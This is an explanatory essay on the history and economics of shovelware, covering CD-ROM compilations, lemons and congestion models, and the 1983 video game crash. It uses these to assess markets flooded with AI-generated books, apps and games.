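# What past shovelware crises teach about markets flooded with generated content

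## What shovelware is and why generated content is compared with it

Shovelware is software, or other content, that a producer makes cheaply and releases in bulk with little care for its quality. The usual example is a console or online store that fills up with hundreds of near-identical video games, so that buyers struggle to find the few worth buying. Software markets have gone through this several times since the early 1980s. Since about 2022, generative AI (systems that produce text, code, images or music on request) has let people make books, apps, songs and pictures in the same way, and games journalists have called the results shovelware too.

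Generated content means books, apps, games, images or music that generative AI produced wholly or largely. It includes a forty-thousand-word book that someone prompted a chatbot to write and then uploaded, but not a novel whose author only used a chatbot to check spelling. For cases in between, researchers have to choose a threshold. In *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, Chakrabarty and Liu (2026) searched self-published novels on Amazon for machine-written passages and set the threshold at a quarter of the text.

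### Where the word comes from

Most accounts trace "shovelware" to the CD-ROMs of the 1990s. A disc held about 650 megabytes, compared with at most 1.44 megabytes for a floppy disk, and publishers didn't have nearly enough new material to fill it. They turned to shareware, programs whose authors let people copy and try them for free, hoping to be paid later. According to the technology site How-To Geek, publishers often downloaded these programs at no charge from dial-up bulletin boards. The raw materials for a disc cost 10 to 15 cents and the printed label and case another 30, while shops charged anything from $1 to $100. Publishers used quantity as a selling point, and one collection was sold as a set of ten discs even though its contents would have fitted on one.

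The earliest citation in Word Spy's *shovelware* entry comes from the trade paper *Computer Reseller News* of October 23, 1989, whose writer was already urging companies to move on from "simply piling" databases onto CD-ROMs. FOLDOC, a free online dictionary of computing, defines *shovelware* more narrowly, as extra software that fills the leftover space on a disc or tape and has no connection with the main product. By February 1994 the computer writer David Pogue was using the word, in a *New York Times* article about cookbooks, for anything that companies rushed onto disc because discs were selling. Only later did "shovelware" come to mean mainly cheap console games, especially those for Nintendo's Wii.

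In its early senses, "shovelware" referred to careless bundling. The shareware discs included *Doom* and *Commander Keen*, two of the best-known games of their day, unsorted among a great deal of junk. Today people usually use the word to condemn an individual product, which makes it easy to forget that a flooded market can contain good products that buyers fail to find.

Cheap, mass-produced content is much older than the word "shovelware". Wright, in *AI Slop Is Older Than You Think*, describes nineteenth-century American newspapers that copied stories, recipes and trivia from one another and lightly rewrote them to fill columns. Scientific American's *The Slop Cycle* starts earlier, with Grub Street, the London district where poor writers turned out pamphlets and hack journalism in the early 1700s, and continues to the roughly 8,000 five-cent cinemas open in the United States by 1908.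 It argues that such floods also trained talent and widened the audience, since Daniel Defoe and Jonathan Swift both wrote for the Grub Street market. That may well be right, but the evidence consists of writers who are still remembered. Neither essay measures how much time readers wasted or how many better writers gave up.

The newspaper editor and the CD-ROM publisher reused existing material, as does the modern developer who makes "asset flips", games assembled from ready-made art and code and reissued with small variations. Someone else had to make that material first, which put some limit on how much shovelware they could produce. A person with a text or code generator can produce a new title as easily as another copy of an old one. Generated content therefore resembles shovelware in its bulk and carelessness, but less so in the limits on its supply.

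### Low quality and machine origin

Generated content is not necessarily shovelware. Simon Willison, a software developer, made a similar distinction when he helped to popularise the word "slop" for unwanted AI output. "Not all AI-generated content is slop," he wrote in a post that Scientific American quotes. He kept the term for material that someone generates mindlessly and pushes on people who never asked for it.

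*When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* (2026), a study of rules for disclosing AI use, models production cost and quality separately. A human creator produces work of quality 1 at cost *c*. A creator who uses AI produces work of quality *v* at cost δ*c*, where δ lies between 0 and 1 and *v* may be below or above 1. A low production cost therefore does not determine whether a work is good. In the model, better work also gets more attention from viewers. This fits videos, which viewers can abandon after five seconds, better than games that people pay for before playing.

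Shovelware also depends on whether the producer cared what *v* was before releasing the work, which the model leaves out. Some producers didn't care long before AI could help them. In the 2000s the studio Data Design Interactive sold *Ninjabread Man*, *Anubis II* and two other Wii games with the same gameplay and level layouts but different artwork. People made all four, so a store that banned machine-made games would have kept them, but it would have rejected a good game whose lone designer had used AI to write the code.

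Some buyers object to generated books regardless of quality, and would rather read a mediocre novel by a person than a good generated one. A store can serve these buyers by labeling generated books, but no one can judge from the label whether a book is worth reading.

### Platforms and gatekeeping

Most software markets have an owner, unlike Grub Street, so they are the better place to look for remedies. A platform is a console, store or service through which outside producers reach buyers. Examples are Nintendo's consoles, Apple's App Store, Amazon's Kindle shop and music streaming services. The outside producers are the studios, authors and musicians who do not work for the platform's owner. The owner typically takes a share of what they earn, so it has reason to want many titles on sale, but also to worry if buyers start to feel cheated.

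Gatekeeping is any rule or process that decides which products a platform admits, keeps or shows. An app store that accepts a game but places it four hundredth in the search results is also gatekeeping, and the developer may find the effect hard to tell from a refusal.

Most of the evidence comes from four cases. Atari's home console ran cartridges from any company, and in 1983 the American video game market collapsed with shops full of unsold games, though how much bad games contributed is disputed. Nintendo entered that market two years later with a console whose lock-out chip rejected unlicensed cartridges. In the mobile app stores, which opened in 2008, Apple checked apps before selling them, while Google at first admitted most apps and later removed those that broke its rules. Valve picked games for its PC store, Steam, by hand for years, then let users vote on them, and since 2017 has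 admitted almost any game whose developer pays a fee.

### Search goods and experience goods

How much gatekeeping a platform needs for a product depends on what buyers can find out before paying. In 1970, the economist Phillip Nelson distinguished search goods from experience goods. Buyers can judge the quality of a search good, such as a drinking glass, by inspecting it in the shop, but they learn the quality of an experience good only by using it. Cars are the standard example of an experience good, because a test drive does not show how the gearbox will behave after a year. Most products fall somewhere between the two.

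Games, books and apps are largely experience goods. A shopper can check a game's price, genre and screenshots, but has to play it to learn whether the controls respond properly or the third hour repeats the first. Readers can tell little about a novel's ending from its cover and opening pages, and a budgeting app may seem fine until it loses someone's records.

Some researchers expected the web to ease this problem. The marketing scholar Lisa Klein proposed in 1998 that free samples and other people's comments could turn experience goods, including software, into search goods. *Has the web transformed experience goods into search goods?* (Nakayama, Sutcliffe and Wan, 2010) tested the idea by comparing four earlier surveys and a small new one, and found no clear shift. The surveys used different products and mostly student respondents, so this is weak evidence in either direction. The paper's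 argument about why the shift might stall is more useful. It grants that digital goods are the easiest to sample, but points out that the seller chooses the sample, and a seller with something to hide will choose one that doesn't reveal it.

Reviews have a similar gap. *Friends, Key Players and the Adoption and Use of Experience Goods* (2024), a study of how friends influence purchases on Steam, treats the store's games as experience goods, whose quality buyers can judge only by using them. It notes that established gaming sites may offer little information about lesser-known titles from small studios. A flood of cheap products consists almost entirely of such titles, so reviewers give buyers the least help with the products they most need help judging.

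Readers cannot always judge a book's quality even after reading it. Economists call a product a credence good if ordinary use never reveals its quality, and vitamins are a standard example. A guide to dietary supplements has a similar problem, because a reader can finish it, enjoy it and still not know whether the advice was sound.

### Four costs

Four costs stand between an idea for a product and a satisfied buyer. The shareware disc shows all of them on a small scale.

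- The **making cost** is what it takes to produce the thing. For the disc publisher it was close to nothing, because other people had written the programs.
- The **listing cost** is what it takes to get the product onto a platform or a shop shelf. It includes entry fees, licences and the time a producer spends waiting for approval.
- The **discovery cost** is what it takes to get noticed once the product is on sale, through advertising, a place in the charts or years of building a readership. The disc publishers economised here too, by printing the number of programs on the box.
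- The **judging cost** falls on the buyer, who has to work out whether the product is any good. On a disc with several thousand programs this meant installing them one after another.

The producer pays the making, listing and discovery costs, and will release a product whenever its expected revenue exceeds their total. Suppose a short guidebook is expected to earn $60. If writing it takes $1,000 worth of an author's time, nobody writes it for the money. If a generator produces it for $5 and the remaining costs come to $20, the book makes a profit of $35, and a hundred such books make $3,500. The drop in the making cost is enough to bring a hundred new titles to market, even if readers want guidebooks no more than before.

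Shoppers spend more effort judging titles as the number they have to look past grows, but producers don't count that effort in their costs. According to Scientific American, slop now costs almost nothing to make, while everyone else has to spend attention and deal with doubt. Economists have studied two ways such a market can go wrong. In the lemons problem, buyers who cannot tell good products from bad may refuse to pay a good product's price. In congestion, there may be so many products that good ones are hard to find, even though buyers would gladly have paid for them.

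Apple's App Store gives an idea of the current scale. *The number of new apps released in the App Store grew 30%* (Sellers, 2026) reports estimates by the analytics firm Sensor Tower of about 600,000 new apps in 2025 and about 560,000 in the first half of 2026 alone. *App Store added nearly as many new apps in H1 2026* (Mendes, 2026) reports that releases doubled over that half-year while downloads rose by 2 per cent, so many more new apps were competing for nearly the same number of downloads. The count includes every new app, generated or not, but Mendes connects the surge with "vibecoding", in which a person describes a program and an AI tool writes it.

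Generative AI has sharply cut the cost of making content, but has done much less to the costs of listing, discovering and judging it. The remedies that platforms and sellers have tried since 1983 can therefore be sorted by whether they depended on the making cost staying high. Some plainly did. A long, polished book used to be evidence that somebody had thought it worth a year's work, and readers and editors could rely on that without thinking about it. Among the other remedies, a licence or an entry fee raises the cost of listing, ranking changes the cost of discovery, and demos, reviews and labels lower the cost of judging.

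Several remedies depend on both how hard it is to list a product and how hard it is to make one. For instance, having staff review every submission by hand is a rule about listing, but the store could afford those staff only because apps took a long time to make, which kept the queue short.

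## Three ways a flood of cheap products changes a market

When production costs fall and thousands of new titles arrive, buyers can lose out through the lemons problem, which begins when they distrust what is on sale, or through congestion. They can also gain, because some of the new titles may be good ones that nobody would have risked making before. Economists have modelled all three effects, mostly with examples unrelated to AI: used cars, junk mail and recorded music.

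### Hidden quality

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) opens by explaining why a new car loses so much value when it leaves the showroom. A buyer doesn't know whether a new car is a good one or a "lemon", American slang for a bad one. After some months of driving, the owner has a fair idea, but people shopping for a used car still can't tell, so good cars and lemons have to sell for the same price. That price is too low for owners of good cars, who keep them, so most of the used cars on offer are lemons.

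Games can follow the same steps. Take some invented figures. A good game is worth $40 to a buyer, and its seller needs $25 a copy to go on making such games. A poor game is worth $10, and its seller needs only $2. If buyers could tell the two apart, both kinds would sell, each at its own price. They can't, but they know from experience roughly what share of the titles on sale, *q*, is good. A buyer will then pay what the average title is worth:

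price = 40*q* + 10(1 − *q*) = 10 + 30*q*

Sellers of good games stay only if the price is at least $25, so *q* must be at least 0.5. With 60 good titles and 40 poor ones, *q* is 0.6 and every game sells for $28, which gives sellers of good games a small profit and sellers of poor games a large one. If 60 more poor titles arrive, only 60 of the 160 are good, so *q* drops to 0.375 and the price to $21.25. Sellers of good games would lose $3.75 on every copy, so they stop selling. Once buyers notice that only poor games remain, the price falls to $10.

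The shop again has 100 titles, but it creates less value than it did at the start. A good game is worth $15 more to its buyer than the lowest price its seller would accept, and a poor one $8 more. Selling one copy of every title used to create $1,220 of value in total and now creates $800. Akerlof made the same point about dishonest trade, whose cost includes both the money that cheated buyers lose and the honest business that no longer takes place.

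The condition for good sellers to stay doesn't depend on the poor seller's $2 cost, so if a generator cuts that cost to five cents, the threshold is still exactly one half. But the generator does change the number of poor titles. In the example, a poor game already made a profit of $26 a copy at the old price, so something else must have held the number at 40, probably the weeks of work that even a bad game takes. Once that work disappears, more people release poor games. Twenty more bring *q* down to 0.5, and the good sellers leave when the twenty-first arrives. Real sellers don't all need the same $25, so in a real market they would leave more gradually.

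Cheaper production can also help good sellers. If AI tools reduce what the seller of a good game needs from $25 to $16, the threshold falls to 0.2, and 60 good titles could stay on the market alongside 240 poor ones. The lemons problem therefore gets worse only if the savings go mainly to poor work. *The Economics of Information Pollution in the Age of AI* (Zhang and Zhang, 2025) assumes that they do, with AI replacing labour in low-quality production but only complementing it in high-quality work. This is plausible for novels but less obviously so for apps, where a skilled programmer may save as much time as a careless one.

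Akerlof also worked out a case with many grades of quality instead of two. Car quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2. An owner values a car at its quality, and a buyer values it at one and a half times that, so every car ought to change hands. But at any price *p*, only owners who value their cars below *p* will sell. The average car on offer then has quality *p*/2, which a buyer values at three quarters of *p*, so nobody buys. Lowering the price doesn't help, because the owners of the best remaining cars then withdraw them too, so no cars sell at any price.

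Good sellers may take longer to leave a digital store than a car market. The owner of a good car can keep driving it instead of selling, but a developer has no use for unsold copies of a game, and an extra copy costs nothing to supply. A good game that is already finished will therefore stay on sale even at $10, but its developer will give up on the next one. The loss may show only a year or two after the price falls, as a lack of good new releases while the old ones remain on sale.

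The argument also depends on buyers knowing only the average quality of what's on sale. Akerlof listed guarantees, brand names, chain stores and licences as institutions that give buyers more information, and software sellers have their own versions, such as demos and reputations. Buyers can recognise some bad titles without this help. A reader can often spot a padded guidebook within a page, and in such cases hidden quality isn't the main problem.

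### Congestion

Suppose shoppers can recognise a good game after inspecting it for a few minutes, but each has time to inspect only three, picked at random. If a share *q* of the titles are good, a shopper finds at least one good game with probability 1 − (1 − *q*)³. When 60 of the 100 titles in a store are good, her chance is 94 per cent. Then someone uploads 1,900 poor titles. All 60 good games are still on sale, and buyers would still pay $40 for them, but only 3 per cent of the titles are now good and her chance of finding one falls to 9 per cent. She would have to inspect about 90 games to get back to 94 per cent.

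Sellers of good games also lose sales. If 10,000 such shoppers visit the store and each one who finds a good game buys one, each good game sells an average of 156 copies before the flood and about 15 after it. At $40 a copy, its revenue drops from $6,240 to less than $600. Some of these sellers will give up, although nobody has lost trust in them.

*Information congestion* (Anderson and de Palma, 2009) studies this problem for junk mail, spam and telemarketing. Recipients can't tell which messages are useful, so they open some at random. A sender who earns $2 from each opened letter will pay 10 cents to send one as long as recipients open at least one in twenty. If sending costs only 1 cent, one in 200 is enough. Cheaper sending therefore brings in senders with less to offer. Each new sender makes the others' letters less likely to be opened but doesn't bear that loss, just as each extra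 boat on a fishing ground leaves fewer fish for the rest.

Recipients stop opening letters once the effort exceeds the average benefit. If the additional senders have less useful things to offer, people open fewer letters than before, which hurts the good senders a second time. Anderson and de Palma conclude that when recipients leave some messages unopened, a small tax on sending raises the total benefit. When recipients open everything, a small subsidy would help instead, because senders ignore the benefit to recipients when they decide whether to write.

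A tax on sending drives out the senders who earn least from each opened message, and their messages aren't necessarily the least useful. If one group of senders earns more per message while giving recipients less, it can afford to keep mailing when the others can't, and it takes over the medium. Anderson and de Palma call this "Gresham's law of junk mail", after the old rule that bad money drives out good. If the profitable group's messages aren't worth opening at all, recipients stop opening anything and the medium dies. An app that tricks people into an expensive subscription resembles the profitable group, since it may earn far more per download than an honest free app.

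The model fits junk mail better than stores because it assumes that the advertised products don't compete with one another, while a store may have four hundred competing puzzle games. It also assumes that people pick at random, but shoppers look at titles, covers and charts first. When Anderson and de Palma let recipients in the model sort their mail by the envelope before opening any, the main results still held.

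Shoppers also judge a product by who made it. *AI-Augmented Research* (Kuhle, 2026) models readers of scientific papers, who can ignore a paper, check it or trust it unchecked. Suppose a reader gains 1 from using a correct paper, loses 2 from using a wrong one, and spends time worth 0.4 to her on each check. She then checks papers by authors who are right between 40 and 80 per cent of the time, ignores authors below that range and trusts those above it. As more papers compete for her time, she gives up more by checking each one. When the time for a check is worth 0.6, she checks only authors who are right 60 to 70 per cent of the time. If writing takes no effort, the range shrinks to a single point at two thirds, and she trusts every author above it without checking and reads nobody below it.

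If a game store followed a similar pattern, famous studios would sell games without anyone examining them, and unknown studios would be overlooked however good their work was. But the cut-off would be lower, because the buyer of a bad game loses only its price and an evening. If the loss in Kuhle's model were 0.25 instead of 2, readers would still take a chance on authors who are right more than 20 per cent of the time. Kuhle also shows that for AI to help newcomers, it has to reduce the cost of checking by a larger proportion than the cost of writing.

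The underlying problem is that production can expand almost without limit but attention can't. *The Economics of Builder Saturation in Digital Markets* (2026) builds a model of market entry around this mismatch. Congestion can also make quality hard to see again, because a shopper who gives each title five seconds is judging by the cover, even if ten minutes would have been enough to judge the product itself. Similarly, in the model in *An attention economy model of co-evolution between content quality and audience selectivity* (2026), good content survives only while audiences can still tell it apart and creators still gain from the extra effort.

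### More draws

In both examples, every newcomer was of poor quality. That is a strong assumption, because publishers are bad at predicting which titles people will like. Only about one new film in ten succeeds commercially, and the figures for books and music are similar. If nobody can predict hits and one title in a hundred becomes a hit, 1,000 releases produce ten hits and 3,000 produce thirty.

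*Quality Predictability and the Welfare Benefits from New Products* (Aguiar and Waldfogel, 2018) measured this effect for recorded music. Worldwide revenue from recordings had fallen by 70 per cent since 1999, yet the number of new releases tripled between 2000 and 2008 because recording and distributing a song had become much cheaper. In the paper's account, a label releases a song if its forecast revenue exceeds the cost of bringing it to market. If forecasts were perfect, a fall in that cost from $1,800 to $19 would add only songs that earn between $19 and $1,800, all worse sellers than anything already on the market. But some of the added songs will be hits if forecasts are poor.

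Aguiar and Waldfogel tested how well a song's appeal can be forecast, using sales of nearly four million digital tracks in 17 countries. They predicted the appeal of songs released in the United States in 2011 from the artist's past sales, the genre, the record label and similar facts. These predictions explained about a third of the variation. Aguiar and Waldfogel calculated that buyers would lose $10.09 million if the two thirds of the 2011 songs with the lowest predicted appeal were removed, but only $0.51 million if the two thirds that actually sold worst were removed. Unpredictability therefore made the extra songs worth nearly 20 times as much. The dollar amounts are small, partly because listeners in the calculation keep every song from before 2011, and Aguiar and Waldfogel put more trust in the ratio. The ratio depends heavily on how well labels can forecast.

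Such calculations rest on a formula for consumer surplus, the value that buyers get beyond what they pay. Reimers and Waldfogel (2026), in *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, use a simple version in which surplus per person is proportional to

ln(1 + Σe^δ)

Here δ is a title's average appeal compared with buying nothing, and the sum runs over all titles on sale. Because of the exponential, a few very appealing titles count for far more than many weak ones. A title with a δ of 2 adds about 7.4 to the sum, while one with a δ of −6 adds 0.0025, so matching the strong title would take nearly 3,000 weak ones. The logarithm makes each further addition count for a little less.

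Since e^δ is always positive, every new title in this formula makes buyers better off, and no flood could harm them. The formula leaves out congestion (the time people spend searching) and hidden quality (the money they waste on titles that disappoint them). That may have been reasonable for music between 2000 and 2011. Songs take three minutes to judge, and artists on independent labels won a growing share of the bestseller lists, so listeners were evidently finding them. It is much less reasonable for a store with hundreds of thousands of new apps.

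The number of hits also depends on the quality of the additional titles. Reimers and Waldfogel illustrate this by comparing 200,000 titles whose quality follows a bell curve with a million titles whose average quality is half a standard deviation lower. The number of titles more than two standard deviations above the old average rises from about 4,550 to about 6,200, but the number more than three standard deviations above it falls from about 270 to about 230. A flood can therefore give buyers more decent titles and slightly fewer outstanding ones. In Reimers and Waldfogel's data on Amazon ebooks, the improvement doesn't reach the best 200 titles in each category and month.

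Generated titles may also resemble one another, which makes surprises less likely. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) compares people working alone with people sharing the work with AI in several ways. Greater use of AI generally raised average quality but reduced variety, which fell fastest when people simply copied the AI's output. A thousand similar, competent thrillers give readers fewer chances of a hit than a thousand varied ones, even if most of the varied ones are worse.

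Cheap production also has a benefit that doesn't depend on luck. *Why Slop Matters* (2026) points out that most niche content has too small an audience to pay for a human to make it. A walking guide to one small valley might have forty readers, who would all be glad of even a mediocre one. Many such cases might add up to a sizeable gain without a single hit, provided that readers can find the content and it gets basic facts right, such as which paths exist.

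### A model of AI as a supply shock

Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Generative AI as a Non-Convex Supply Shock*, try to weigh the benefits of cheap content against the noise it creates. "Non-convex" refers to the shape of production costs. AI can make anything up to a certain quality for almost nothing but can't exceed that quality, whereas the cost of human work rises steadily with its quality. A creator who could do slightly better than AI would have to bear the full human cost for a small improvement, so nobody does. The least skilled creators leave the market, those in the middle switch to AI, and only the most skilled go on working without it, so work of middling quality disappears.

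On the buyers' side, someone who buys a product of quality *q* (here a grade, not the share of good titles) at price *p* gets

θ*q* − *p* − β ln(1 + η*D*)

θ measures how much the buyer cares about quality, and *D* is the volume of AI content. The last term is the noise cost, the trouble of shopping in a market full of such content, with β for how much noise bothers buyers and η as a scaling factor. Cheaper AI lowers prices but increases *D*. Zhang and Zhang argue that there is a critical value of β, and that above it a fall in the cost of AI reduces total welfare even though prices fall.

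Their simulation sets AI's cost at 5 per cent of a human's and its quality ceiling at 65 per cent of the human one. In the baseline, the share of consumers who buy anything rises from 14.4 to 48.2 per cent, and total welfare more than triples, from 0.264 to 0.952. Welfare rises steadily with AI volume when β is 0.5, falls sharply when β is 2.5 or more, and rises and then falls at values in between. According to their table of parameters, they set β at 2.0 in the baseline because it produces a rise followed by a fall. They therefore built the curve into the model, and nobody has measured β in a real store, so the simulation can't show whether generated content has made buyers worse off.

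Several other assumptions limit what the model can show about shovelware.

- **Buyers see quality.** They know *q* before they pay, so the lemons problem can't occur. The only harm comes from noise.
- **Only AI content makes noise.** A thousand careless games by human studios would cost buyers nothing, and an excellent game made with AI does as much harm as a bad one. The tax on AI output that Zhang and Zhang recommend has the same flaw, as it would fall equally on both games.
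- **Volume means adopters.** The model defines *D* as the number of producers who use AI, so someone who uploads a hundred books counts the same as someone who uploads one.
- **The first titles do the most harm.** With β at 2 and η at 1, the first unit of AI content costs each buyer about as much as the hundred units between 100 and 200. That makes some sense in a store already full of junk, where another thousand titles hardly matter, but not in a store with a hundred games.

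The proof of the welfare result also has a weak step. It relies on the noise driving out the buyers who care most about quality. But everyone in the model bears the same noise cost, and those buyers get the most from any product, so they should be the last to leave. In the paper's appendix, the buyers who care least drop out. Welfare could still fall, since everyone who stays bears the noise cost, but not for the reason given. The paper also misstates the fall in the average price, reporting 72.3 per cent when its own prices and market shares imply about 42 per cent.

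The model includes ordinary competition, which the used-car and junk-mail arguments leave out. In the simulation, the price of human work falls from 2.32 to 2.00 and its share of the market falls from 14.4 to 12.8 per cent. This happens because a cheaper, adequate substitute has arrived, not because of distrust. It hurts human creators, but buyers gain from most new technologies in the same way.

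### What each force predicts

The three forces leave different traces in a market's records.

| | Prices | Good sellers | Usage | Hits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden quality | Fall for good and poor titles alike | Stop releasing, beginning with those whose work costs most | Buyers spend less overall | Fewer |
| Congestion | Hold up for good titles | Leave when too few buyers find them, unknown sellers first | Total stays about the same, and most titles get almost none | Fewer, and mostly from known names |
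| More draws | Change little | Mostly stay | Total rises, while the average per title may fall | More, some from sellers nobody would have backed |

The table omits average quality because it will usually fall in all three cases. A store where most new games are terrible may be in serious trouble or may be offering more good games than ever. Prices and the number of hits are more informative. If good titles keep their price while their sales shrink, buyers still trust them but have trouble finding them. If the number of hits rises, the extra titles are probably doing some good.

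Each of these measures is hard to interpret. Prices can also fall because of cheap substitutes or because shops are clearing unsold stock, and on a sales chart either may look just like distrust. A rise in the number of titles with any sales doesn't prove that buyers gained, since those sales may have been taken from other titles. Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues, for instance, found that the number of books with sales on Amazon grew faster than their total revenue.

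Hits are also hard to count. A bestseller list has a fixed number of places, so it can't show whether the number of good titles has changed. Researchers have to count titles above a fixed level of quality or compare titles of the same rank, such as the 500th-best, across years. Most infer quality from sales, downloads or the number of ratings, as Reimers and Waldfogel do, so a good book that nobody finds counts as a bad one. Where congestion is severe, such studies will therefore undercount the good titles in a flood and attribute to poor quality what is partly a failure of discovery.

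## What collapsed in the 1983 video game crash

Between 1982 and 1985, home video game sales in the United States fell from about $3 billion a year to about $100 million. Reports from the time describe shops with far more cartridges than they could sell, good games among them, and customers who bought more games than before once prices dropped. These reports cast doubt on the common explanation that anyone could publish for Atari's console, too many companies did, and buyers disappointed by bad games gave up. That explanation would make the crash the clearest example of the lemons problem in software.

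### An open cartridge slot

Atari released its home console, the Video Computer System or VCS, in 1977 and renamed it the 2600 in 1982. Each game came on a cartridge, a plastic case with a memory chip inside. The console ran any cartridge that fitted the slot, but at first nobody outside Atari knew how to program the machine.

Some of Atari's most successful programmers then left the company. *The Great Market Crash*, Stilphen's enthusiast history of Atari's fall, reports that the marketing department circulated a memo in 1979 showing how much each game had earned. Four programmers worked out that their games accounted for 60 per cent of Atari's $100 million in cartridge sales. One of them, David Crane, was earning $20,000 a year. They asked for credit and a share of the revenue, and when Ray Kassar, Atari's chief executive, refused, they founded Activision, the first independent publisher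 of console games. Atari sued but couldn't get a court order to stop the sales, and in 1982 it settled in return for royalties.

After the settlement, other companies saw that they could publish games for the console too. The engineer Jerry Lawson had already reverse-engineered it and was selling a programming manual. The historian Alexander Smith pointed out in *Ep. 14* of the Video Game History Foundation's podcast that such manuals didn't teach anyone to make a good game. Atari had built the machine for simple games like *Pong*, with four or five objects on the screen, and few programmers could make it do much more.

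Until 1982, the main competitors were Atari and the toy company Mattel, whose combined profits had grown from less than $80 million in 1979 to $471 million. TIME's *Video Games Go Crunch!* (1983) counted at least 30 firms in the video game market by the end of 1982, including CBS, 20th Century-Fox and the breakfast cereal company Quaker Oats. The number of games on sale for the Atari console rose from about 100 in June 1982 to more than 400 by December.

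### Ordering twice what they could sell

The number of titles grew fast, but the number of cartridges did more immediate damage. In 1980 and 1981, shops and distributors never received as many games as they ordered, so they learned to order too many. Smith gives the example of a buyer who expects to sell 200,000 copies and orders 400,000, assuming the manufacturer will deliver half. Some buyers also placed the same order with two distributors. This works only while games are scarce, because once the factories catch up, buyers receive everything they ordered.

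Atari made the problem worse by asking for orders early. The technology blogger Farquhar, citing a *New York Times* report of December 1982, writes that Atari asked its distributors in October 1981 to commit to orders for almost all of 1982. Atari had about 80 per cent of the market at the time, but by the time the cartridges arrived, dozens of other companies were selling games for the same console. Stilphen adds that Atari let distributors return unsold stock for credit, so they had little reason to order carefully.

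Manufacturers could see that the orders were unrealistic but couldn't tell by how much. Mattel, with about 15 per cent of the market, received orders for about a billion dollars' worth of games. "We knew the number was too high," its electronics president told Smith. A new batch of cartridges took about three months to make, so a company that produced too few couldn't make more in time for the season. Atari's staff also didn't match customers' payments to their orders, so they often couldn't see which customers were ordering more while they still had unpaid stock.

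Smith estimates that companies produced about twice as many cartridges as people wanted. Jim Levy, who ran Activision, had expected the whole market to buy about 60 million in 1982, and Atari alone made roughly that many. TIME reported a smaller surplus in October 1983, with some 35 million games in inventory, a little over half of the previous year's sales. Both estimates may be roughly right, since shops had been clearing stock for months by then.

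People usually blame the crash on two Atari games. Atari made 12 million copies of its *Pac-Man* in 1982, when about 7 million households had the console, because some executives believed that people would buy the console just to play it. Some did, and Atari sold close to 8 million copies. Atari's parent company, Warner Communications, paid at least $20 million for the rights to *E.T.* and insisted on having the game in shops for Christmas 1982, which left the programmer five and a half weeks to make it. Stilphen puts production at 4 to 5 million copies and sales at about 3.5 million. But according to The Engines of Our Ingenuity, a University of Houston radio series, shops returned 3.5 million of 4 million copies.

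Even if shops did return that many, about 4 million unsold copies of *Pac-Man* and 3.5 million of *E.T.* would make up only roughly a fifth of TIME's 35 million surplus cartridges, and less than a sixth of the surplus on Stilphen's figures. The cartridges that Atari buried in a New Mexico landfill in September 1983 later became the best-known symbol of the crash, but they numbered about 728,000, or 2 per cent of the surplus.

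The trouble became public in late 1982. On November 1, Atari cancelled its contracts with all of its 130 to 140 distributors and kept working with only a few of them. The distributors it dropped returned their unsold games, and Atari had to give them refunds. Over the Thanksgiving weekend, Atari's sales to distributors and shops almost stopped. On December 8, the company announced that sales for the quarter would rise by 10 to 15 per cent instead of the 50 per cent it had forecast. Shares in Warner, Atari's parent company, lost 42 per cent of their value in about two weeks, although Atari was still making a profit.

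### How closeout prices undercut new games

A shop with too many games could normally try to return them to the publisher, but many of the new publishers had no money for refunds and soon closed. Quaker Oats shut down its games division, U.S. Games, in April 1983 after a year in the market. Data Age, a small Californian publisher, filed for bankruptcy protection. Closeout dealers bought failed publishers' stock for next to nothing, and stores such as K-mart piled it on tables and in bins.

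Newspaper advertisements show how far prices fell. In December 1982, a department store advertised *Amidar* and *Spider-Man* for the Atari console in The Post-Crescent (1982) of Appleton, Wisconsin, at what appears to be $19.99 each, down from a regular price of $32.99. Eleven months later, Ardan, a chain of catalogue showrooms, advertised the same two games in The Battalion (1983), a student newspaper in Texas, at a regular price of $10.97 and a sale price of $4.97. The table shows some of Ardan's other offers.

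| Game | Publisher | Regular price | Sale price, November 1983 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *E.T.* | Atari | $22.97 | $4.97 |
| *Raiders of the Lost Ark* | Atari | $31.97 | $4.97 |
| *Space Invaders* | Atari | $27.47 | $7.97 |
| *River Raid* | Activision | $25.47 | $7.97 |
| *Ms. Pac-Man* | Atari | $29.97 | $14.97 |
| *Robot Tank* (new) | Activision | $29.90 | $14.97 |

Owners of other consoles got similar bargains. Mattel halved the price of every cartridge for its Intellivision console and sent two more free to anyone who bought two, so four games cost about as much as one had before.

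A parent with $35 to spend on a child's birthday could now buy one new game or several old ones. Smith imagines the parent deciding that the games all look alike and that five presents are better than one. Publishers needed the $35 sale to pay for the next game. Activision lost an estimated $3 million to $5 million in three months of 1983, even though its new games *Robot Tank* and *Enduro* were hits. Discounting was part of the reason. The table shows that at least one shop was selling *Robot Tank* at half price while still advertising it as new.

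TIME estimated that the industry sold a third more cartridges in 1983 than in 1982 for about the same revenue, which implies that the average price fell by about a quarter. Shops normally stocked up for Christmas in October, but that year they held back because their shelves were already full. Over the next two years, many of them stopped selling video games altogether or gave the space to other products.

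### When sales fell, and by how much

Accounts of the crash differ on several main figures. Gellene's *Joystick Lives* (*Los Angeles Times*, 1988) gives sales of $3 billion in 1982, $2 billion in 1983 and $100 million in 1985. Tannenbaum's *Video Games Revive and Makers Hope This Time the Fad Will Last* (*Wall Street Journal*, 1988) has the same figure for 1985. Smith puts the peak at about $3.2 billion and the low point between $100 million and $200 million. Some popular histories date the $3.2 billion to 1983, which doesn't fit Gellene's figures or the reports of price-cutting that year. Sales therefore fell by 93 to 97 per cent in total, probably from a peak in 1982.

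Sources disagree about sales in 1983 itself. Gellene's figures imply that sales fell by a third, but in October TIME described revenue as flat. Stilphen quotes *IEEE Spectrum*, an engineering magazine, which in January 1984 put the year's growth in industry sales at about 25 per cent. These sources may be measuring different things, since the 25 per cent looks like a count of cartridges and TIME was writing before Christmas. In July 1983, VGPavilion's *VCS Market 'Healthy as Hell' According to Atari Exec* (1983) reported Atari's statement that cartridge sales in April had been 10 per cent higher than a year earlier. This may well have been true, since deep discounts would raise unit sales.

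Reports of Atari's losses also differ. In mid-October 1983, TIME reported that the company had lost $356 million so far that year. A week later, the Christian Science Monitor's *Video games blinking out* put the loss at more than $500 million. TIME's figure probably covers only the first half of the year, since Farquhar cites a *Washington Post* report of a $535 million loss over three quarters. In 1982, Atari had earned $320 million on sales of $2 billion.

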